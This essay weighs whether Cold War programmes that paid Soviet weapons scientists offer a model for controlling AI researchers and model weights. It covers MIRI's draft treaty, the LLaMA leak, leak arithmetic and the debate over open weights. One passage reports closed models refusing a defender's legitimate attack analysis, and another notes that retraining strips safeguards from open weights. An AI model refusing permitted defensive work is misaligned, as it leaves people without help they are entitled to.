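An earlier version, Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, would have monitored researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment. The November 2025 draft dropped that word, which brings it a little closer to the practice of the ISTC, whose staff kept records of scientists' work but did not follow their movements.

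### What the draft takes from the ISTC and Operation Paperclip

Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC on monitoring because the centre kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in contact with foreign scientists. They also cite it on incentives. The agreement could put AI researchers out of work, and the commentary presents the ISTC as evidence that rewards can complement penalties in keeping them away from restricted research. However, neither article provides for paying anyone. Article IX has penalties, interviews and auditors, and the idea of paying researchers appears only in the commentary.

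The ISTC is a fairly good precedent for incentives. Scher and colleagues expect most AI researchers to want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", which is close to what the committee believed about the Russians in 1996. The draft also leaves researchers plenty of legal work that would use their skills, just as the ISTC let laser physicists work on detecting gas leaks.

Employing the experts is a weaker precedent for monitoring. The ISTC's auditors could check only the days charged to its projects, and scientists accepted those checks because they had applied for the money. Under Article IX, people would face questions whether or not they had been paid. A defender of the comparison could reply that payment would make the monitoring tolerable. A researcher who draws a stipend has a reason to stay in touch, and officials would notice if that person disappeared.

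The two arrangements also differ in whom they would guard against. The ISTC's donors feared that scientists would leave against their own government's wishes, and the Russian government helped keep them from leaving. Article IX has to detect a government hiding its own scientists in a secret project. Yet the draft allows a researcher's home state to oversee the interviews, so a Chinese engineer might have to answer questions about a secret Chinese laboratory in front of a Chinese official. The draft therefore relies on other sources as well. Article X would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and it leaves the American and Chinese intelligence services free to investigate independently.

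Three months before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) gave a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, that called checking compliance with a research ban one of the plan's "big question marks".

The draft's other example of payment is Operation Paperclip, also called Project Overcast, the secret programme through which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War. Scher and colleagues see it as a precedent for controlling researchers "by simply paying them well" to serve the state's interests. But the engineers then built rockets for the US Army. Paperclip shows that a government can keep experts from a rival by employing them, which is useful if it wants to control who has the skill. MIRI wants to stop the work altogether, and a government that hired the best AI researchers might be tempted to have them continue it for the state,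 as the Army did with the Germans.

Immigration is another way to keep experts from working for a rival. The commentary cites a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other high-technology fields. This too moves the skill to a friendlier country but does not eliminate it.

The authors don't claim that this history proves their plan would succeed. They write that a precedent shows that a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Scher made the same point in the talk, where he cited past controls to answer people who think that regulating AI research is unthinkable. The ISTC is good evidence on the narrow question of whether such a plan can be put into effect, since governments that had recently been enemies set it up and kept it running for years.

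### How many people the plan would have to reach

Part of the precedent's appeal is that few people seem able to build the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the public documents for six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail to count. They think only hundreds of people are critical to the work. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a leading model.

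If these figures are right, the task is smaller than that of the ISTC, which estimated the core Russian weapons workforce at 10,000 to 20,000. But Luan was estimating how many people he would trust with a very expensive project, and the number who could do the work with less money or more mistakes must be larger. Scher and colleagues also write that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

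In the interview *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Luan also said that a leading laboratory's job is to build "a factory that repeatedly churns out increasingly better models". If he is right, some of the skill lies in the organisation, so individuals are less decisive, and hiring away a laboratory's leaders might slow its work without stopping it. The draft accounts for this by placing auditors inside organisations as well as interviewing individuals.

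The small numbers matter only while people do most of the research, a condition Scher stated himself. Once AI systems do the work, inspectors would have to find out what the systems were being used for, which he thought would be much harder. In 2025, according to the draft, some large technology companies already credited AI with a substantial fraction of their code. AI's share of the work has grown since then.

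### Models that already exist

Paying researchers can affect which models they build next, but it does nothing about the weights of models they have already trained. The draft would let people continue to run existing models on monitored chips, though it would ban further training of those models beyond 10²³ operations.

Scher and colleagues defend the choice by saying that their goal is to prevent a more dangerous model from being built. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They accept that the argument would fail if a model capable of catastrophic harm already existed, because governments would then have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Models have become much more capable since August 2025, so the defence is now weaker.

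A better reply for someone who wants to pay AI researchers is that the weights need separate controls, as Soviet warheads and plutonium did. Nobody expected the ISTC to secure those. The National Research Council listed finished weapons, components and knowledge as separate routes by which weapons could spread, and noted that governments had other programmes to deal with them. Payment can then be justified as one measure among several, but it remains unclear how much any control can do about a file that people have already copied.

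### What matching AI researchers' pay would cost

The ISTC could pay Russian scientists several times the local wage at very little cost to its donors. Doing the same for AI researchers would be expensive, because companies compete to hire them and pay them very well.

For a rough estimate, suppose that 150 leading researchers earn $10 million a year each, including shares, and that the other 4,850 technical staff at the top companies earn an average of $1 million. Both salaries are guesses for illustration. The headcounts come from Luan and from Scher and colleagues.

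| Group | People | Assumed annual pay | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers | 150 | $10 million | $1.5 billion |
| Other technical staff | 4,850 | $1 million | $4.85 billion |
| Total | 5,000 | | $6.35 billion |

The total for one year is about seven times what all donors committed to the ISTC between 1994 and 2010. It is also about 145 times the ISTC's direct grants in 2005, which went to five times as many people. Even if the assumed salaries are twice what they should be, the cost is still more than $3 billion a year.

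The best reply is that nobody would have to match today's salaries, because companies pay them for the research that the agreement would ban. If the ban held, those jobs would disappear and the payments would compete only with the legal work that remained. The agreement would thus create the kind of unemployment that made the ISTC's modest grants attractive. If a stipend of $300,000 a year, another guess, was enough, paying all 5,000 people would cost $1.5 billion a year, which the United States and China could easily afford.

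But this works only if nobody outside the agreement is hiring. A government that stayed out might want just ten of the leading researchers, and offering each of them $50 million would cost it $500 million. The coalition could not know in advance whom that government would approach, so it would have to match the offer for all 150, at a cost of $7.5 billion. The ISTC never tried to match such offers. Its defenders relied on most scientists' wish to stay at home and on Russia's control of the rest, and accepted that a few might sell their expertise. MIRI's plan has less room for such losses, because MIRI believes that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

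## The view that copying defeats the precedent

The objection from copying concerns AI models themselves, whereas MIRI's draft is about the people who build them. A government could keep a physicist's skill away from foreign buyers by employing the physicist, but this does not work for a model file, which cannot be withdrawn once it is public.

Two works supply most of the premises for this view. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should guard the most dangerous models as they guard weapons secrets. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes rules for deciding which models a developer may publish. Both appeared before MIRI's draft, so neither was written in reply to it. Applying their premises to the ISTC requires a small further inference.

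### Why nobody can pay a file to stay

Redirection programs paid for scientists' working time. That time is rival, meaning that a scientist who spent 50 days on an ISTC project could not sell the same 50 days to Iran. The economist Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) separates rivalry from excludability, which is an owner's ability to keep other people from using a good, and describes technology as "non-rival, partially excludable". A firm can keep a design secret, but perhaps only for a while. The weights of a closed model fit that description. A developer that publishes them can no longer keep others from using them, but the weights are as easy to copy as before.

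Because a design is non-rival, its owner can still use it after someone steals it. In a later paper, Romer points out that Du Pont could still use its secret process for making Lycra after the alleged theft of it. Non-rivalry would also undermine an attempt to buy back stolen model weights. A smuggler who surrenders a kilogram of enriched uranium no longer has it, but a criminal group paid to hand over its copy of a model could keep a duplicate, and the government paying them would have no way to tell.

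Payment also depended on human motives. The ISTC's defenders relied on scientists' need for a wage, their wish to stay at home and their pride in their work, and the centre could stop paying anyone who broke the rules. A copy of a model has no salary to lose, no family to stay near and no loyalty to a country or laboratory. A government could try to bargain with the owners of the copies instead, but their number would keep growing. The Soviet Union had trained a fixed number of weapons designers by 1991, and nobody else could quickly become one. Anyone can get a copy of a published model by downloading it, and paying owners not to misuse their copies would give more people a reason to download one.

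Copying was already part of the problem in the 1990s. Soviet scientists could sell copies of technical documents, as Tucker warned, and a grant for 50 days' work did nothing to prevent that. This weakness was tolerable because a document does not contain its seller's tacit skill. A weights file contains whatever the model can do, including skills that nobody has written down, so copying is a much larger part of the problem for AI models.

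The last step in the argument is that a public release is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers cannot recall weights once they have released them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban a user or withdraw the model from use.

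A developer can cut off access to a model it hosts. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. No developer could switch off a model that people were running on their own computers.

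If all these steps are right, the control that matters has to come before a model is released or stolen. Redirection, by contrast, began when the scientists already had the skill and were free to leave.

### What the two proposals would control

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the most capable models away from terrorists and small hostile states. They compare a model's weights to a bioweapon "cookbook", which is "irreversibly proliferated" once somebody publishes it. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further, so a developer cannot rely on having taught it to refuse dangerous requests.

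Hendrycks and colleagues worry less about a rival superpower stealing the weights than about the public release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction. They argue that release "may pose a far greater threat" because it would reach terrorists, whom they consider far more likely than superpowers to create bioweapons. Rival superpowers would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore secure weights against well-funded terrorists and insiders, but would not try to secure them against the most capable states.

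They write that at most American AI companies, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers, and many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all these people to protect the weights would drive their talent abroad. So a policy focused only on the weights could cause the kind of brain drain the ISTC tried to prevent.

Better pay would also do little about the insiders Hendrycks and colleagues describe. One is an employee who publishes the weights because they believe everyone should have access to the technology. Another is a researcher who visits an adversarial country, where officials press them to reveal confidential research ideas. Better pay might help with an employee who was short of money and open to a bribe, which is closer to the danger the ISTC was meant to address. For the others, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest closer vetting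 of staff and giving access to the weights only to people who need it.

Their main international proposal is a ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They do use the Soviet collapse as a precedent, but for controlling materials. They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped contain the threat from unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia, as a reason to think China might agree to keep track of its AI chips. This fits the argument from rivalry, because a chip, like a kilogram of uranium, can be in only one place at a time.

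Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, write that open-weight models "come with no undo button" because people can copy and redistribute them indefinitely. Legal terms do little to change this. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes.

They nevertheless reject a general ban on publication, since published models are useful in research and business. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and argues that restricting access may make AI less safe. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a defined danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would either release it only to researchers whose credentials it had checked or keep it in a "sandbox", where researchers can use it without getting the weights.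 Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

Both proposals work only if someone finds out what a model can do before its developer publishes it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing in advance for the worst misuse, including by people who retrain the model to do harm. It also recommends research on tracing harmful models that are already circulating, because prevention may fail.

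### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried something like the credentialed tier in February 2023, when it offered the weights of LLaMA, then an advanced language model, to researchers it approved case by case. Someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan in early March, according to the security news site CyberScoop. People soon shared the files over BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another without a central server, and anyone could then get the model without Meta's approval.

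In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive. The *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2023) asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading. The number of researchers matters because each one approved had a complete copy. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers and letting researchers use it there.

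The letter also mentions that Stanford researchers built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and put it online, then took it down when it gave wrong and troubling answers. Removing the chatbot was easy but had no effect on the copies of LLaMA. Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the LLaMA leak led to an ecosystem of derivative models.

The leak shows how fast weights can escape, but it is poor evidence of how much harm follows. LLaMA was weak by the standards of 2026, the senators worried mostly about fraud, spam and harassment, and Meta later published the weights of its more advanced models itself. The leak also points to a problem with the tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose. Requiring approved researchers to meet security standards should lower the chance that any one of them leaks a model, but a scheme that sends out the weights still creates many holders,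 and the weights escape if even one of them leaks. Their sandbox avoids this by letting researchers use a model without receiving a copy.

### What partial success is worth

Arithmetic shows why one leak matters so much. Suppose N people each hold something dangerous, and each independently has a chance p of passing it on over some period. The expected number of transfers is N × p. Each person has a 1 − p chance of not passing it on, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one transfer is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

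Now suppose that a payment programme halves p.

| Holders (N) | Chance for each (p) | Expected transfers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 39.4% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 2.5% |

With 1,000 holders, the programme halves the expected number of transfers, from ten to five, but hardly changes the chance of at least one. Which result matters depends on how the harm arises. If each scientist who goes abroad adds about the same amount of danger, keeping five out of ten at home removes half of it. But if the first public copy of a model serves everyone who wants one, the other nine add almost nothing, and preventing five of the ten leaks removes less than 1 percent of the expected harm. To bring the chance of at least one leak down to 10 percent, the programme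 would have to cut p from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent.

This is the strongest form of the copying objection, because it applies even if payment would work on people. The ISTC could lose a few scientists and still be worth its cost, but a programme with the same success rate would almost certainly fail if applied to 1,000 holders of a weights file.

The assumption about scientists is slightly too favourable to the ISTC. If ten specialists had moved, one who could solve the problem that had stalled a weapons programme might have mattered more than the other nine together. But even that person would have helped only one programme, whereas Iran and North Korea could both download the same model file.

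### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula treats the holders as independent, and they rarely are. Soviet scientists all lost their pay at about the same time and for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a collapse in funding, that each of 1,000 people then has a 10 percent chance of selling, and that nobody sells otherwise. The average person's risk is still 1 percent and the expected number of transfers is still ten, but the chance of at least one is only about 10 percent. A government could halve that chance by halving the chance of a collapse, but halving each person's chance of selling during a collapse would have almost no effect on it.

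Model weights can have shared weaknesses too. If several companies depend on the same software, a single flaw in it could expose all their weights, and fixing that flaw would do far more good than the table suggests. So the copying objection is weaker where the main danger has one cause that somebody can remove.

The view is also weaker where there are few holders. A closed model's weights are kept in a few places, so the last two rows of the table describe them better than the first two. With five holders, halving p nearly halves the chance of a leak. Reducing the number of holders works just as well, which is the reason for restricting access to staff who need it. The people who guard the file matter a great deal here, and like the Soviet scientists, they have salaries and families.

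But a developer can also publish its model's weights on purpose, and other developers cannot stop it. If ten companies had equally dangerous models and each had a 20 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would do so is 89 percent. Halving each company's chance would lower that only to 65 percent. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic had warned might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025, DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Anthropic's caution could protect the public only from its own model. R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, however, because the benchmarks did not measure the specific danger that worried Anthropic, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge.

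The table also treats every transfer as public, but a thief may prefer secrecy. An intelligence service that steals a rival's best model would lose its advantage over other countries by publishing the file. If only one transfer in ten becomes public, lowering p from 1 percent to 0.5 percent reduces the chance of a public copy from 63 percent to 39 percent with 1,000 holders, so partial success is well worth having. Secret theft is also closer to the old fear about Soviet scientists, which was that one buyer would get their skills and others would not. However, a thief who has kept a copy secret for a year can still sell it or lose control of it later.

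Finally, newer models overtake old ones, so a leak may only bring forward what would have happened anyway. AISI compared leading open-weight models with closed ones on tests of hacking skill. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On these figures, leaking a closed model with leading hacking skills would give the public comparable skills about four to seven months early.

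Delay then becomes a sensible goal. If p is each holder's chance of leaking the weights in a given year, 1,000 holders at 1 percent would produce a first leak after about five weeks on average, and halving p would add only another five. With five holders the average wait is 20 years, by which time the model would be obsolete. A developer that keeps its weights in a few places needs to protect them for months, and may well succeed.

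This comfort is limited because AISI's figures cover only hacking, and AISI does not know whether open models will soon match the large jump in ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. More importantly, a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen will still be able to do so in five years, even if better models have appeared. Four to seven months may be long enough to repair the most important computer systems, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine could take much longer.

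Researchers also matter to the race between models. Abiri argues that leads in AI fade within months partly because people change jobs and take their expertise with them. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law can cover particular facts, but not the general skill a researcher has built up. Paying researchers to stay might limit the spread of that skill, which guarding the weights does not do.

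## The view that expertise was never as movable as feared

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks a Soviet specialist who went to Tehran usually would not have taken a dangerous skill along. In her account, the skill belonged largely to teams and the places where they worked, so a government that hired one or two people would have got much less than it hoped for. Defenders of the ISTC assume that the skill would have moved with the specialist, and so do people who think the precedent doesn't apply to AI because models can be copied.

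Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is about people. It applies to a model file only if the file, like an emigrating scientist, leaves most of the skill behind. Unless that is true, the evidence doesn't support the similar-sounding views of some writers on AI, who think governments worry too much about dangerous models spreading or that trying to stop the spread would do more harm than good.

### Why hiring a scientist rarely buys a weapon

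Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* that a programme can gather all the information and expertise it needs and still fail, because success also depends on how its leaders organise and manage the work. She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan for her 2014 book of the same name, which *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* quotes at length.

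Her theory starts from tacit knowledge and adds communal knowledge, which a team builds by working together and no member has in full. Making a biological weapon takes about five stages: developing a suitable germ, working out how to grow it in quantity, running trial production, testing on animals, and building a device that spreads the germ without killing it. Different specialists handle each stage, and they have to keep consulting one another. A virologist who emigrates therefore takes only the virologist's share of the knowledge needed to make the weapon.

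Knowledge that works in one laboratory may also fail in another. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview by Hear This Idea, describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year at a New York laboratory learning to crush cells into an extract for growing poliovirus. He could do it by the end of the year but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different. This is a single civilian case, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley took from a colleague's research, but the technique was standard and he had learned it from skilled practitioners.

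Weapons work takes years to learn as well. The Soviet Union staffed Vector, its virology centre, with leading civilian virologists and had specialists from another weapons institute train them, but they still needed about five years to learn the work. American veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades. Experience with anthrax is little help with plague. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that Soviet teams at three institutes spent 20 years developing a strain of plague that resisted antibiotics. Documents could not replace experience either, as staff at a plant in Kazakhstan found when they tried to produce another institute's anthrax weapon.

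The book compares five programmes, and the results were poor for the money.

| Programme | Duration | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion (estimate) | Bombs filled with several traditional agents; work on engineered germs stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal with half a dozen agents and no missiles to deliver them |
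| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

The last three rows are weaker evidence about the Soviet scientists than they look, because Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo began with nobody who had made a biological weapon, whereas the fear in 1991 was about people who had. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that Soviet veterans would have an advantage even after 30 years away from the work. Under her theory, they would still need time, the right colleagues and a well-run organisation. A secret programme is especially hard to organise well, because its leaders keep teams apart to prevent leaks and they promote people for loyalty. South Africa, for example,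 put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

### Why few people sold, and who could have

In *Diversion of Nuclear, Biological, and Chemical Weapons Expertise*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) argued that the danger extended beyond scientists to skilled technicians, retirees, and administrative and support staff who could provide sensitive information. This fits the idea that a team's knowledge is spread among its members. It also points to a gap in redirection, because American officials favoured projects with many senior scientists, which were unlikely to include retired technicians.

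Parachini and colleagues also rejected a simple supply-and-demand model, in which unpaid specialists would sell their skills to hostile governments that wanted them. They thought it overlooked the barriers and disincentives that had kept the number of actual cases low. The barriers Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes help explain a different point, why a buyer might have gained little from such a sale.

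If both are right, the effects multiply. Suppose, using invented fractions, that one willing seller in ten completes a deal and one deal in five gives the buyer a working capability. Then 100 willing sellers produce two capabilities, and a payment programme that halves the number of willing sellers prevents one. A programme could therefore greatly reduce the temptation to sell and still have only a small effect on the spread of weapons.

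### When paying a team preserves its skill

The theory implies that redirection could help preserve weapons skills. Tacit skill fades without practice, and communal skill fades when a team breaks up, but American money generally kept former biological weapons scientists at their old institutes, often with the same colleagues and germs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that in the early 2000s she too thought this was the safe approach. She changed her mind after studying how particular institutes worked.

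At some of them, the scientists' skills were mostly personal, and she sees no problem with paying those people to stay. At others, the important knowledge was shared among a team, and the grants helped keep together a team that could later have moved abroad as a group or worked for a revived Russian programme. In her book, she directs this criticism at Nunn–Lugar, formally the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. She also objects that it supported people only while they worked at certain institutes, so scientists who left still had their skills but no longer had the support. She wanted the programme to focus on the most dangerous people and give them reasons to leave the field.

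Her alternative has a drawback that she does not fully address. Scientists who scatter into ordinary jobs are harder to track than a team in one building, and RAND's point about technicians and retirees suggests that some of them could still have had expertise to sell. Breaking up a team makes most sense if a buyer would gain little from hiring its members individually.

### Criticism from other scholars

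Most reviewers welcomed the book. Nolan (2016), in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, discussed it in the context of past exaggerated forecasts, such as a 1998 commission's warning that several states could have intercontinental missiles within five to ten years. North Korea tested such missiles in 2017, so the commission was partly right, but its timing was much too early.

*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) was also favourable but raised harder questions, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied to them. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, complained that she never said clearly what counted as success. He cited the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk, which he thought might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city. Yet her book describes the Soviet Union as still struggling to perfect an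 anthrax weapon years later.

She replied that a footnote defined success as a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered. Of the five programmes, only the Soviet and American ones met that standard. Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still in development. Her reply settles the definition but doesn't answer Hymans's worry, because an unfinished agent could apparently have killed on a huge scale. It is somewhat reassuring that the agent came from one of the largest weapons programmes in history.

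Hymans and another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, also wondered how such a badly organised programme had achieved anything. Hymans suggested that its size and fragmentation had helped by giving scientists places to hide from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that some institute directors had worked around the system. She added that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had only matched the American one, despite a 20-year head start, and that the director of South Africa's programme had used his freedom from political control to enrich himself.

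These are reasonable answers, but they make the theory hard to test, because bad organisation explains the failures and unusually good directors explain the successes. Montgomery had wanted a table comparing every programme on every factor, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought it might oversimplify. Without a comparison of that kind, the theory is better at explaining past programmes than at predicting how a new one would do.

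Montgomery also asked why governments should discourage such programmes if they mostly waste a hostile state's money. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". So she does not think the barriers are permanent, and it matters what might lower them. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asked whether the argument would hold for CRISPR, a tool that makes editing genes much easier. In the later interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that after ten years of alarm about CRISPR, scientists were still learning how to use it.

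It is also uncertain how far a theory about biological weapons applies to other kinds. The cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax but attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes a disagreement on this point. One study of the cult suggested that chemists can work from documents alone, while biologists need hands-on skill. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that even using a bread machine takes tacit knowledge.

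### Why nuclear controls may be the wrong model for AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the parallel argument about AI from different premises. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, they argue against an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. They object first that AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Second, AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium, which a bomb-maker must have and which a few governments can withhold. Third, a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and even an old bomb transforms its position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

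Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn think this control is temporary and already incomplete, because smugglers have taken chips to China and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn would rely on standards bodies and existing industry regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

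The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was enforceable at all partly because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

This is a good argument against copying the nuclear inspection system, but it has less force against the ISTC, which dealt with people. Horowitz and Kahn also pass over the danger of misuse too quickly. They call it uncertain and compare AI to a larger supply of physics PhDs, which also makes weapons easier to build but which nobody regulates like a weapon. But physicists take years to train and, unlike AI models, can't be copied.

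Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that dangerous abilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers". The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* explains these as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability. She considers this approach more realistic and less authoritarian than nonproliferation. By AISI's figures, the buffer for hacking was recently four to seven months, so a government would have to start preparing almost as soon as it saw the first demonstration.

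### The case for publishing weights

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated 24 July, is the most prominent recent case for wide access. It argues that open-weight models let small companies, universities and hospitals use advanced AI cheaply and keep control of their own data. It concedes that developers cannot control released weights, but argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

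Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The staff then used a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and made progress.

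The example shows that safeguards can get in a defender's way, but not that everyone needs the weights, since Anthropic could have given a vetted defender a version with fewer restrictions. Attackers can also download GLM-5.2, which did best of the open models on AISI's tests of hacking skill. Wide access improves security only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. That is plausible for software, where one repair can protect millions of computers, but much less plausible for diseases.

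The signers also compare open weights to open-source software, which many programmers can inspect for flaws. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, objects that nobody can read weights the way programmers read code. It argues that the signers have quietly replaced the claim that people can understand an open model with the weaker claim that they can test it. Testing is valuable, but people can do much of it on a hosted model.

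Many signers would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run their own models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the same purpose. Huxiu notes that start-ups depend on cheap open models, many of them Chinese, and would otherwise have to pay closed suppliers. It also found that the first 25 signers included the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, as well as a lobbying group whose creation the two firms had led.

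OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to leading closed models, did not sign the letter at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI later signed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reported that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The list that Microsoft hosted that month includes Google but not Anthropic. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its open competitors, and Nvidia has one in their success. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they do not make the arguments wrong.

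### The premise that would join the two claims

Weapons skill may have barely moved in the 1990s, but that is a reason for governments not to worry much about open models only if a copied model, like a copied document, lacks the tacit and communal skill that made weapons so hard to develop.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts something close to this. She calls technologies "imperfect representations of their designers' knowledge", which users need experience to adapt and repair. When her interviewer imagined a machine that could tell researchers whether their cells looked healthy, she doubted that a technology could hold that kind of knowledge. In the interview, which was online by February 2024, her example of AI's weakness was ChatGPT inventing quotations. Models have improved a lot since then, but her point about physical skill does not depend on that example.

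Others reject the premise. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* recommends her book but disputes her optimism that the barriers will stay largely intact as biotechnology advances. People who want to ban publishing models as capable as an expert virologist must also believe that the model file would carry a dangerous share of the virologist's skill. Whether models can replace hands-on laboratory skill is still disputed.

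Horowitz and Kahn's argument does not depend on expertise being hard to move, and neither does the letter's. Horowitz and Kahn write that technical knowledge "can be copied and shared indefinitely", which is nearly the opposite of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says about weapons expertise. They oppose nuclear-style controls because they expect such controls to fail, and the controls could fail even if a model carried the whole skill.

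Her recommendations also differ from theirs. She opposes restrictions on scientific publication, because papers contain so little of the skill, but she wants governments to work harder at stopping weapons programmes from acquiring expertise. She favours inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons, partly because a secret team loses its skills when its work is interrupted. She also criticises the more than $60 billion that the United States spent on biological defence after 2001, so she is unlikely to support anyone who would rely on better defences.

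The premise is most plausible for biological weapons, because somebody still has to grow the germ, and least plausible for hacking, because a model can write and run the commands itself. It also covers tacit skill better than communal skill, which is spread across a team. An emigrating virologist knows one part of a team's work, but developers train a model on the writings of many kinds of specialist, and a user can set several copies to work together. Even if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that a model has no hands, her reason for discounting a lone scientist may therefore not apply to it.

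## Did paying scientists stop them from selling their skills?

Schweitzer (2000) judged in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets by the end of the 1990s, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to look for work as traders and handymen. Defenders of the ISTC credit its grants, but people who think the original fear was exaggerated would expect much the same outcome without them.

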